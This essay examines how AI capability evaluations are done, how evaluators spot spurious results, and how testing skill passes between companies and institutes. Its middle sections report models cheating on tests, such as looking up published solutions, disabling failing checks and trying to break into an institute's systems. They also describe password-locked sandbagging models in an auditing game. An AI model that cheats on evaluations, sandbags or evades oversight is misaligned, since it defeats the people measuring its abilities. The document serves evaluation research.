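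METR's partial safeguard is to have a third party read the transcripts and check that the evaluators explained each failure and handled it correctly. This could expose a spurious failure that someone had labelled as real, but it is much less likely to reveal a better approach that the evaluators never thought of, because the transcripts would not show it.

The guides mainly lack advice on how to think of that better approach. When a failure is real, METR tells evaluators to train the model or improve the scaffold, but doesn't explain how to choose among the hundreds of possible changes. A beginner with two weeks to work on a scaffold would still not know where to start.

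Starace's poor predictions about scaffolds suggest that even experts may lack this knowledge, not just the ability to express it. If experts too proceed largely by trial and error, the main things a beginner lacks are time and money. The records that NAAIMES calls for could help settle this by showing whether experienced evaluators reach a good set-up in fewer attempts than beginners.

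## Can a checklist tell a real result from an artifact?

Evaluators can follow METR's rule to fix every spurious failure only if they notice which failures are spurious. Software bugs, refusals, small token budgets or a model that underperforms on purpose can make scores too low. Scores can also be too high because the model has memorised the answers, exploited a weakness in the scoring or guessed well. In a test for dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is usually worse, because the developer may then release the model with too few safeguards.

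Since 2025, evaluators have published a fair number of their own mistakes, often explaining how they found them. These cases give some idea of whether a written rule would have caught the same mistakes, though they leave out mistakes nobody has noticed yet.

### Scores that are too low

In METR's February 2026 comparison of scaffolds, a researcher picked out tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's usual scaffolds and read those transcripts by hand. METR's scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so the researcher re-scored the affected runs.

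A beginner could follow that procedure, sorting the tasks by the difference in score and reading from the top. But it requires a second result to compare with. If the scoring code had rejected the same answers from every scaffold, there would have been no difference to investigate, and the tasks would just have looked hard.

A simpler rule is to test the scoring code on correct answers in various layouts before the test begins, but this catches only the variations somebody thinks of. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a similar fault in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to rerun the code behind published research. When the expected answer is that a line on a graph is blue, the scoring fails an agent that answers "light blue". Someone who had tested for stray spaces could easily have missed that.

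The software defect in Starace's study was harder to overlook, because it made runs crash. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the published client software could not read. A patch fixed only part of the problem, leaving 314 spoiled records, mostly from the two planning scaffolds. Starace therefore reported the results both with the spoiled runs counted as failures and without them. For Claude Opus 4.7, leaving out the spoiled runs widened the gap between scaffolds on the harder questions from 14 points to 28. On the easier questions it cut the gap from 13 points to 3, since ReAct had been ahead there largely because the other two scaffolds kept crashing.

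The rule "Report crashed runs separately" is easy to write, but a tester who follows it still has to decide which of the two figures to believe. The error code came from a tool for fetching web pages, so the crashes may have happened mainly on questions where the agent was already having trouble finding a page. In that case, the runs that finished were on easier questions than average, and 28 points is too high.

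A small token budget doesn't cause a crash, so an agent that runs out of tokens can look just like one that can't do the task. A graph can help a lot in telling the two apart. METR plotted each agent's score against the tokens it had used, and tried the larger budget because the curve for Claude Code had not clearly levelled off.

### Scores that are too high

In 2025, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, searched its past test records for cheating. A language model flagged suspicious transcripts, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from past competitions, CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved a puzzle by looking up a published solution three times, and o3 once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the program it was supposed to fix, in which somebody had already fixed the bug. o4-mini passed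 five tasks by tricks such as switching off the check that was failing.

Someone who read only a few transcripts would probably have missed these cases. There were five such passes among 498 tasks, so a reader who opens 20 of o4-mini's transcripts at random has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one (1 − (493/498)²⁰).

In another case, agents found the answer to a Cybench puzzle in a settings file that CAISI had accidentally left accessible to them. A checklist could have prevented this completely, because a program can search the agent's files for the answer before the test starts.

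Unclear instructions partly caused some of the cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that CAISI's prompts had never told models not to look up solutions to the puzzles. On another test, the prompt banned looking up any further information, although CAISI thought it reasonable for a model to download the program's source code. CAISI rewrote these rules and cut off internet access in its coding tests. The clearer rules also gave the model that searched for cheating a better description of what counted, which reduced its false alarms.

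An evaluator can deal with lucky guesses before the test by counting the plausible answers. Mohl and colleagues point to a task in which a program must print a single digit, so an agent that fakes the program has a 10% chance of passing. Under the rule that one success in ten attempts counts as a solution, ten independent guesses succeed 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On Cybench, where the answer is a long string, CAISI saw every model try guessing and none succeed.

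Memorised answers are harder to write a rule for. In one security test that Mohl and colleagues examined, the agent used a secret key that was not in its instructions or anything it read during the test. It had apparently remembered the key from public information. Neither the automated scanners nor the human grader could determine whether this spoiled the test or was a fair use of public knowledge, which real attackers also have. A rule could settle this either way, but someone would first have to decide what the test was for.

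Newer models still try to cheat. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports attempts by every model it checked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, there were five models, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs. Asking the models about the cheating didn't help much, because they called it wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

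A security alarm revealed the institute's most striking case. Somebody had set up a task incorrectly, so no model could solve it. A model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. The institute would probably have caught the mistake if it had had a rule that a person or program must solve each task in its final set-up before any model attempts it.

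### Reading transcripts by procedure

The best evidence that people can turn recognition into a procedure comes from work on transcripts. In UK AISI's study of security transcripts, published in October 2025, staff read failed attempts at ten tasks and came across the model that apologised through the flag tool. They then set out to measure how often it did so.

Most transcripts ran to between 100 and 800 messages, but about 30% of this model's were bunched at around 800. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". A keyword search also gave 30%, and found apologies in 10% of another model's transcripts. Once someone had read the first transcripts, a program could do the rest, and the graph of transcript lengths might have revealed the fault even if nobody had read any.

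UK AISI also had a language model check individual messages for less obvious signs, such as a claim that the task was impossible. Checking 90 failed attempts cost about £30 per sign. The staff checked only some of the labels by hand, so they could not give an error rate.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives that figure for refusals. The researchers, from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, had looked into a set of Cybench results because the scores were unexpectedly low. Searching for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, because models phrase them in different ways. The researchers therefore defined four categories, from honest effort to persistent refusal, and had a language model label whole transcripts. On 400 runs that a researcher had also labelled, the model's F1 score for spotting refusals was 0.998. (F1 combines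 the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are right, and 1 is perfect.) The model chose the right category 99% of the time.

That is about as good as a procedure can get, on a fairly clear-cut question. Even so, the researchers had to widen one category to include models that gave up and blamed the task, which they noticed while checking the labels. The scanner could then apply the new definition to any number of transcripts.

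Dubois and colleagues also list signs that a transcript is worth reading, such as success in suspiciously few steps, or a model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. A beginner can sort transcripts by these signs.

Mohl and colleagues tried the same approach on four kinds of flaw that are harder to define. They wrote scanners, improved them on one set of transcripts, then froze them and tested them on held-out transcripts. The table compares two language models running the same scanners, with human graders' verdicts taken as correct.

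| Flaw in the test | Real cases found by GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's flags that were right | Real cases found by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can pass by guessing | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Agent can get at the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Required answer format is unclear | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

About five out of six flags for broken tools were false alarms. Commands often fail in these transcripts, and only someone who knows how the designers meant the test to work can tell which failures matter. In CORE-Bench, for instance, installing missing software is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often flagged the missing software as a fault, while Sonnet 4.6 correctly treated it as intended.

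The figures are rough. Human graders confirmed only ten cases of broken tools in the whole test sample, and they could see the scanners' verdicts while grading and often disagreed about what counted. Both models are also out of date, and Mohl and colleagues had not tried to optimize their performance. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, but it would still need to be told what the designers intended. CAISI found that its own scanner became significantly more reliable when given the intended solution to each task.

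Mohl and colleagues also worked out when a reader can stop checking transcripts. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain a certain flaw and a careful reader spots it 80% of the time. The reader has a 4% chance of finding the flaw in each transcript, and the chance of reading 75 transcripts without finding it is just under 5% (0.96⁷⁵). So someone who reads 75 at random and finds nothing can be fairly confident that the flaw affects fewer than one in twenty. A scanner that catches only half the cases would need to check about 120 transcripts.

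This is a much clearer stopping rule than "best effort", but the 80% needs a basis. A reader's chance of spotting a flaw that nobody has described might be close to zero, in which case reading a thousand transcripts would not help much. Scanners also can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in the transcript, such as many faults in scoring code. METR's researcher could spot the problem with line breaks because a correct answer had received a failing score, which a reader can notice only with both the score and the right answer.

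### The experimenter's regress

Each of these errors left something to check, such as a crash, an apology or a correct answer marked wrong. An evaluator who concludes that a model lacks an ability may have no such evidence to check.

Collins described this problem in physics. Around 1970, Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing, which could mean that there were no waves to find or that their detectors were poor. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but physicists needed a good detector to find out what the right result was. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. Builders of the TEA laser had avoided this problem because anyone could see whether a laser worked.

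Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model can't carry out a long attack on a practice network. Her report is sound if her elicitation was good, and good elicitation brings out the ability if the model has it. But she was trying to find out whether the model has it. If a colleague suggests another scaffold and the model fails with that one too, he can always suggest one more.

The regress mostly affects negative findings, since one genuine success settles the question. But trying to show that a success was genuine can lead to the same regress. The UK AI Security Institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results contain no undetected cheating by models, but this claim is only as reliable as its methods for detecting cheating.

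Collins concluded that physicists end such disputes by persuading each other, since no experiment can force them to agree. Weber had a technical reply to every criticism, but his colleagues stopped taking him seriously anyway. One objection to Collins's view is that physicists can calibrate a detector by feeding it an artificial signal of known strength. If it misses the signal, it is a poor detector. Collins answered that calibration assumes the artificial signal affects the detector as a real one would.

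### Models with a hidden ability

The evaluator's version of the artificial signal is the known-answer model. Researchers usually make one by password-locking, which means training a model to do badly at a task unless its prompt contains a certain string of text. They can use the password to show that the model still has the ability, then check whether an evaluator without the password can bring it out some other way.

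*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists *The Elicitation Game* (2025) among the earlier studies that used such models to test elicitation. In the later study, by UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, evaluators also had to distinguish models that were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test, from models that were simply weak.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. One, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on nearly everything unless it received its password. Another, Oak, underperformed only on security puzzles, and its password was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the description of its tools. The other three were honest, but the red team had made them look strange. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages, and Yew was a copy of a small public model with useless layers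 added to make it look bigger.

A second team of similar size had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers, but was not allowed to train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. The team put the chance that each honest model was sandbagging above 90%, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". These percentages may be exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident accusations.

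The team had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and its sense of what looked odd misled it. Yew was the small model and behaved like it, and the team had an openly labelled copy of that model for comparison. But Yew looked bigger, so the team expected more of it and grew suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. An automated transcript reader did no better with Baobab, treating a score of 49.9% as a sign of deliberate calibration because it was so close to 50%.

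New prompts raised the scores of some honest models more than Cedar's, and so did some prompts unrelated to the task. The team also trained probes, simple programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

In a second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It trained a suspect model on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model, and then tested the suspect again. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tasks, and the team's estimate that it was sandbagging went from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared Maple. But it ran out of time before it could try the method on security puzzles, dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, and finished with a result of two out of five.

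Afterwards, the researchers found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by about 35 points. So training on one example brought out the hidden ability of both sandbaggers. It was less useful for identifying them, because some honest models also improved by around ten points.

That second weakness matters less for most tests of dangerous abilities, because an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do doesn't need to know why it did badly before. Someone with the technical skill to train a model could follow the rule "Train the model on one correct solution and test it again" without any intuition for how models behave. In this game, the rule worked better than 160 hours of expert investigation. It requires permission to train the model and a correct solution to train it on.

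### Do planted abilities resemble natural ones?

Collins's objection to calibration applies to these results. Training has switched off an ability in a password-locked model in a fairly simple way, and a little more training can switch it back on. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities might be harder to elicit from a model that underperformed for reasons of its own, perhaps because it would adapt to the evaluator's attempts. Such a model might also be easier to catch, since it might reason about its plan in writing, which Cedar and Oak did not need to do. The study also had only one team of evaluators, and both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model.

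Most elicitation gaps have causes other than sandbagging. A model may score low because it wasn't given the 50 million tokens it needs, or a setting that preserves its earlier reasoning. An evaluator could be excellent at unlocking password-protected abilities and never think to change that setting. Success with planted abilities is therefore evidence of skill with only one cause of low scores, perhaps an uncommon one.

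The researchers' known answer, the models' performance with their passwords, is also uncertain. After training on one example, Cedar did better than it did with its password, and Oak gained about 35 points, far more than the 13 its password unlocked. The training may have taught the models something new, or the passwords may not have brought out everything they could already do. In the second case, performance with the passwords was only a lower bound on the models' ability.

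Evaluators could reduce both problems by also practising on gaps that nobody planted. If a developer makes a discovery like OpenAI's about the ARC-AGI-3 settings and keeps it private for a month, it can give outside evaluators the model with the old settings and see whether they find the improvement. The best score so far might still not be the highest possible.

### Errors that nobody expects

A checklist works well on errors that somebody has already described and that leave a trace a reader or program can recognise. Within a few months of a person noticing refusals, a scanner could detect them reliably. Scanners are starting to detect looked-up answers too, and crashes and guessable answers hardly need a scanner. But somebody first had to notice the refusals by reading a transcript or wondering about a low score, and the same will probably be true of the next kind of error.

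Surprise is an unreliable guide, though, because it depends on what the evaluator expected. If she expects a new model to score 40%, and a bug lowers its score from 55% to 40%, she has no reason to look for the bug. Conversely, the team that accused Yew was surprised by a valid result because its expectation was wrong.

Two written rules would make evaluators less dependent on surprise. They could record the score they expect before each test, as Starace did with predictions about scaffolds, so that they can't decide afterwards that they had expected a strange result. They could also read a random sample of transcripts even when the score looks right, since a reader who finds a correct answer marked wrong needs no intuition to see the problem.

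Neither rule helps much when a model works sensibly but fails because nobody gave it the approach that would have worked, since this failure looks the same as a real lack of ability. If the evaluator has a correct solution and is allowed to train the model on it, doing so may reveal the difference. Otherwise, somebody has to think of the better approach and try it.

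## How does the skill pass from one organisation to another?

Most people who can think of that better approach learned how by working on advanced models, and few organisations have had such models. A government institute or nonprofit that wants the skill can hire from those organisations, exchange staff with them, or place its own evaluators inside a company for a few months. Physicists who wanted a working laser in the early 1970s relied on similar visits and exchanges.

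### Hiring from the companies

UK AISI began by hiring, and reported in February 2024 that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, along with 23 new researchers, since October 2023. By May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers, had announced an office in San Francisco, and had appointed Jade Leung, from OpenAI, as chief technology officer. By October 2024 its chief scientist was Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

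Adam Beaumont joined the institute in 2025 and was its director at the end of that year. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) praises colleagues with "direct experience of the frontiers of AI" but doesn't say how many of them once worked for a developer. That number would help show whether the institute still depends on companies for its skill or now trains most of its own people.

The US institute, now called CAISI, also hired from this small field. Paul Christiano, who became its head of AI safety in 2024, had led a team at OpenAI and then founded the research group from which METR grew. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, moved in the other direction, joining Anthropic in 2025. Her background was in law and economic policy, so Anthropic presumably gained knowledge of government rather than skill in testing models. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*,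 published in the newsletter Transformer in 2026, reported that Chris Fall would be CAISI's next director.

Moves like these are weak evidence that skill has moved as well. Suppose an evaluator leaves a company in the summer of 2025 to join an institute. If her old contract allows it, she can tell her new colleagues on the first day which settings suit the company's models. They can learn to spot odd transcripts as she does only by working with her. She also believes that a bigger token budget rarely helps on security tasks, but this stopped being true with the models released that November. Her former colleagues probably noticed within weeks, because they were using the new models before anyone else. She may go on setting the budget too low for a year, and her new colleagues may copy her because she has more experience.

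A new hire brings her former company's know-how as it stood when she left, and some of it will soon be wrong. An office in San Francisco may help, since staff there can keep meeting people who still work on the newest models.

Nobody appears to have measured whether hiring experienced people improves an institute's results. Scores rise with nearly every new model, so a rise after someone is hired isn't evidence of that person's skill. A better test would give the recruit an old model that the institute has already scored, with the same tools, time and budget as the original team, and measure how much she could raise the score. She would still have a slight advantage, because she would know about methods published since. Until somebody runs such a test, the case for experienced hires rests on what practitioners say and on experience in other crafts.

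### Secondments and mentors

Institutes can also lend each other people. The April 2024 agreement between the UK and US institutes to test models together covered "expert talent transfers" as well as shared research and access. They jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

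In a joint test, each team can watch the other decide which failures to pursue and when to stop, which a finished report seldom explains. How much they learn probably depends on how long they work together in person. The Glasgow physicists still couldn't reproduce the Russian sapphire result after each group had made a first week-long visit to the other, and a secondment that consists mainly of meetings may not be enough either.

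MATS, a research programme for people entering AI safety, gives each newcomer an experienced researcher as a mentor for a few months. Many of the mentors work at AI companies, institutes or nonprofits. This is close to an apprenticeship, because the newcomer chooses experiments and the mentor comments on the choices, including ones that neither would have thought to put in a manual. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, went through the programme.

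Figures on where MATS alumni work don't show what they learned there. The programme turns away most applicants, so the people it accepts might have done well anyway. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative. Many participants study questions other than testing, such as how models work internally, so alumni who work at safety organisations aren't necessarily evaluators.

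UK AISI has also tried buying skilled people's work without employing them, by offering a bounty in November 2024 for new evaluations and scaffolds. An institute can run a scaffold it has bought, but it doesn't employ the person who knows how to change it when the next model fails in a new way.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators began to work inside AI companies. The main argument for this was that they needed more access to models. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), pointed out that outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some dangerous behaviour appears much earlier, during training or while the company's staff use the model.

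In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. A team from METR started on these terms in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, but it cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

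In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same level of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce, a nonprofit, agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, calling its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

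The table gives the terms of three arrangements. In the first, METR assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It did the assessment at Anthropic between August and October.

| Evaluator and company | Staff and time | What the company can keep out of print | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Any information that isn't public | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
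| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

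The other two arrangements at OpenAI are harder to compare. METR will look for misbehaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, and will set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Much unwritten knowledge passes between people in conversation, and Apollo Research's terms include a rule about publishing it. If an OpenAI engineer explains over lunch why a certain check misses things, Apollo can publish the point only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from hearsay and may make engineers more willing to speak freely, but it also means that six evaluators may learn something useful that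 others can't read about.

Those six people will still have learned it. A confidentiality agreement can stop an evaluator from repeating what the engineer told her, but she can hardly stop being suspicious of that kind of check. When she tests another company's model the following year, she may examine such checks first without mentioning OpenAI. A company that lets evaluators in for a few months is therefore probably, intentionally or not, training them too.

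### Inside information or skill?

Evaluators who work inside a company gain both information and practice, and one may contribute more than the other to a better report afterwards. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned (pursuing aims that nobody intended). Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

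METR changed its view because it had seen examples that other people hadn't. A careful outsider with no testing experience might have drawn the same conclusion from them. Experience would have mattered if METR had known to ask for the examples, or had noticed something in them that Anthropic's staff had missed.

In a case from November, what passed between the organisations was closer to pure information. Anthropic had estimated in its public report in August that AI less than doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the estimate was less certain in the private version. METR took figures from that version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anyone good with numbers could presumably have done this if Anthropic had shown them the figures.

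METR's wider conclusion took much more judgement, because access to the evidence did not settle how to interpret it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to Brinsa, most of the staff who worked on the assessment took this view, which suggests that some did not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain how to put it together.

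Much of the skill in reviewing a company's report may lie in asking questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, when METR reviewed an Anthropic report from February 2026, it read five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. A beginner could have read the five passages but might not have known which questions to ask. Even if the company answered all her questions, it might not mention something she needed to know.

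Evaluators could separate the value of private information from the value of experience with fairly little effort. METR's staff could read the public version of a report and write down their conclusions and how confident they are, then do the same after reading the private version. Because the same people would be judging both times, the difference would show roughly how much the private information helped. To measure the value of experience, METR could ask a few capable scientists from another field to do the same exercise under the same confidentiality rules.

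If good testing depends mostly on information, a regulator should demand access and worry less about whom it sends. But access would achieve little for an inexperienced team if experience matters more. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argues in the EconoTimes article that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Redaction also limits what other evaluators can learn from the finished work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about AI's effect on the company's research, to keep it from rival developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But evaluators elsewhere who want to learn how to judge such evidence can't study it alongside METR's reasoning.

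Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent. Cotra, who works with METR, gives the example of its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She thinks careful readers can interpret the findings about as well as she can. They would find it much harder to repeat the investigation, because the prompts and code contain much of the know-how.

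### Skill and independence

Evaluators who learn from a company's staff also get to know them, and may come to depend on them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

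METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator afraid of offending Anthropic would probably have left that out, so the review is some evidence that METR's present staff will publish conclusions the company may not like. It doesn't answer the point about authority, because Anthropic could still end the arrangement after a worse report.

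Loyalty aside, people who learned to test models at one company may all overlook the same things. One of the red-teamers in Ren and colleagues' study had noticed that testers who know how a model was made tend to look for faults along the same lines. An institute that fills its senior posts from two or three companies may take on the assumptions those companies share, and its results will then agree with theirs because of those assumptions rather than because both are correct.

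Evaluators can also have financial ties to the companies they evaluate. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment for its assessment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic. It had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

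Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic's announcement of the arrangement called pooled or government funding better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Spread evenly, that is at least $400 million a year between them, which could pay for a great many evaluators. But experienced evaluators are scarce, so Accenture will have to train most of its people or hire them from organisations like METR. If it hires them, skill will move from an evaluator that takes no fees to one that the developer pays.

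The usual remedy for divided loyalties is a cooling-off period, in which someone who leaves one side has to wait before working for the other. OpenAI's protocol for its assessors provides for such periods and for disclosure of conflicts. The argument for cooling-off periods is that an evaluator who hopes to work for the company later has a reason to be lenient with it now, even if she doesn't admit this to herself.

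The argument against making former company employees wait before they join an institute is that their skill goes out of date in the meantime. If the leading models change every three months, a year's wait covers four generations, and a former employee may arrive knowing a lot about models that nobody uses any more. A long wait also makes the move less attractive to people who could join another company instead. A rule that suits bank supervision, where last year's experience is still mostly valid, could leave an AI institute with independent staff who can't find many flaws.

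In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who care most about safety to leave the leading companies. If many of them did, institutes and nonprofits could hire from a much larger pool of experienced people, at least for a year or two. The companies would lose some of the staff most likely to notice a problem early. Outside evaluators would also lose some of the employees willing to explain to them what a document leaves out. METR's fifteen interviews would have been less useful if the most worried employees had already resigned.

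An institute can hire these people and still keep its tests independent. It could hire a former OpenAI employee at once and keep her off tests of OpenAI's models for a year or two. Most of her skill at reading transcripts and improving scaffolds should work on Google's or Anthropic's models too, so the institute would lose mainly her inside knowledge of one company. If the institute needs that knowledge, she could help design the test of her old employer's model, while a colleague who has never worked there decides what the results mean.

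## How far have other expert crafts been written down?

Experienced people are scarce, and moving them between organisations is slow. An institute could train its own evaluators faster if somebody wrote the skill down. Members of other crafts have also said that nobody could write down what they know, and researchers have sometimes been able to test this claim. Two psychologists wrote much of one craft's skill down on a single page, while a practitioner of another craft tried to write a textbook for his successors and gave up.

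### Sexing chicks

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females before spending money on feed, but obvious differences such as the comb take a month to appear. Professional chick sexers tell the sexes apart on the first day by looking at a bump about the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and are right more than 98% of the time. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that expert sexers claim they often have no idea how they decide.

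Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the sexers were seeing. Irving Biederman, a psychologist, had puzzled on and off for almost two decades over a published set of 18 pictures without working out which features separated the males from the females. He and Margaret Shiffrar asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part that mattered in the pictures. Once they knew where to look, they could see that the bump bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

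They then tested the rule on 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. Everyone first sorted the 18 pictures by sex. Half of the group, all from one university, spent about a minute reading a page that explained where to look and what the shapes meant, then sorted the pictures again. Their average score rose from 60.5% to 84%. The other half, at a second university, had no instructions, and their average score fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professional sexers averaged 72% on the same pictures.

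The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Before the instruction, how hard novices found each picture correlated only weakly with how hard professionals found it (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, so the novices were probably using much the same cue as the professionals.

The test was rather different from the job, so it doesn't show that a minute's reading can replace years of practice. The pictures showed mainly rare and difficult types, and weighting them by how often each type occurs raises the professionals' score to 84.1% and the novices' to 89.8%. A sexer with a live chick can also squeeze the bump to see its shape better. One photograph made a hollow bump look as if it bulged, and all five professionals got it wrong. The page also didn't teach the novices how to hold a chick open without hurting it.

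The sexers estimated that they needed 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, but more than three years to reach their best, about 99.4%. They spent much of the extra time learning rare types. One hatchery in the 1960s paid its sexers a cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97.2% of the time (35/36) to earn anything. A sexer with 89.8% accuracy would have owed the hatchery about $2.67 for every hundred chicks.

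None of the sexers had seen pictures like these, including one who had attended a school for chick sexing. Their skill had gone unwritten largely because nobody had drawn such pictures, which makes much of it relational in Collins's terms. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested an album of the rare types, so that trainees could compare in an afternoon examples they would otherwise meet over several years. Evaluators could compile a similar album of misleading transcripts, with the cause of each. A beginner might learn to spot refusals and cut-off instructions from one page, but would need the album for faults that turn up once in 5,000 runs.

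### Formulas against clinicians

Biederman and Shiffrar's rule described what the experts were already doing, but a rule can also use a different method and outperform experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predictions were about questions such as how well a student would do or whether a patient would become violent. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

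William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies in 2000 that compared professionals' judgments with a formula's, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. So the formula did at least as well in 94% of the studies, though it did better in slightly less than half.

Lewis Goldberg found in 1970 that a formula can even be more accurate than the expert it imitates. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, estimated statistically how much weight each clinician gave to each of 11 scales, and built a formula for each clinician from those weights. On new cases, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the formula is consistent, while a clinician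 may judge the same profile differently on different days.

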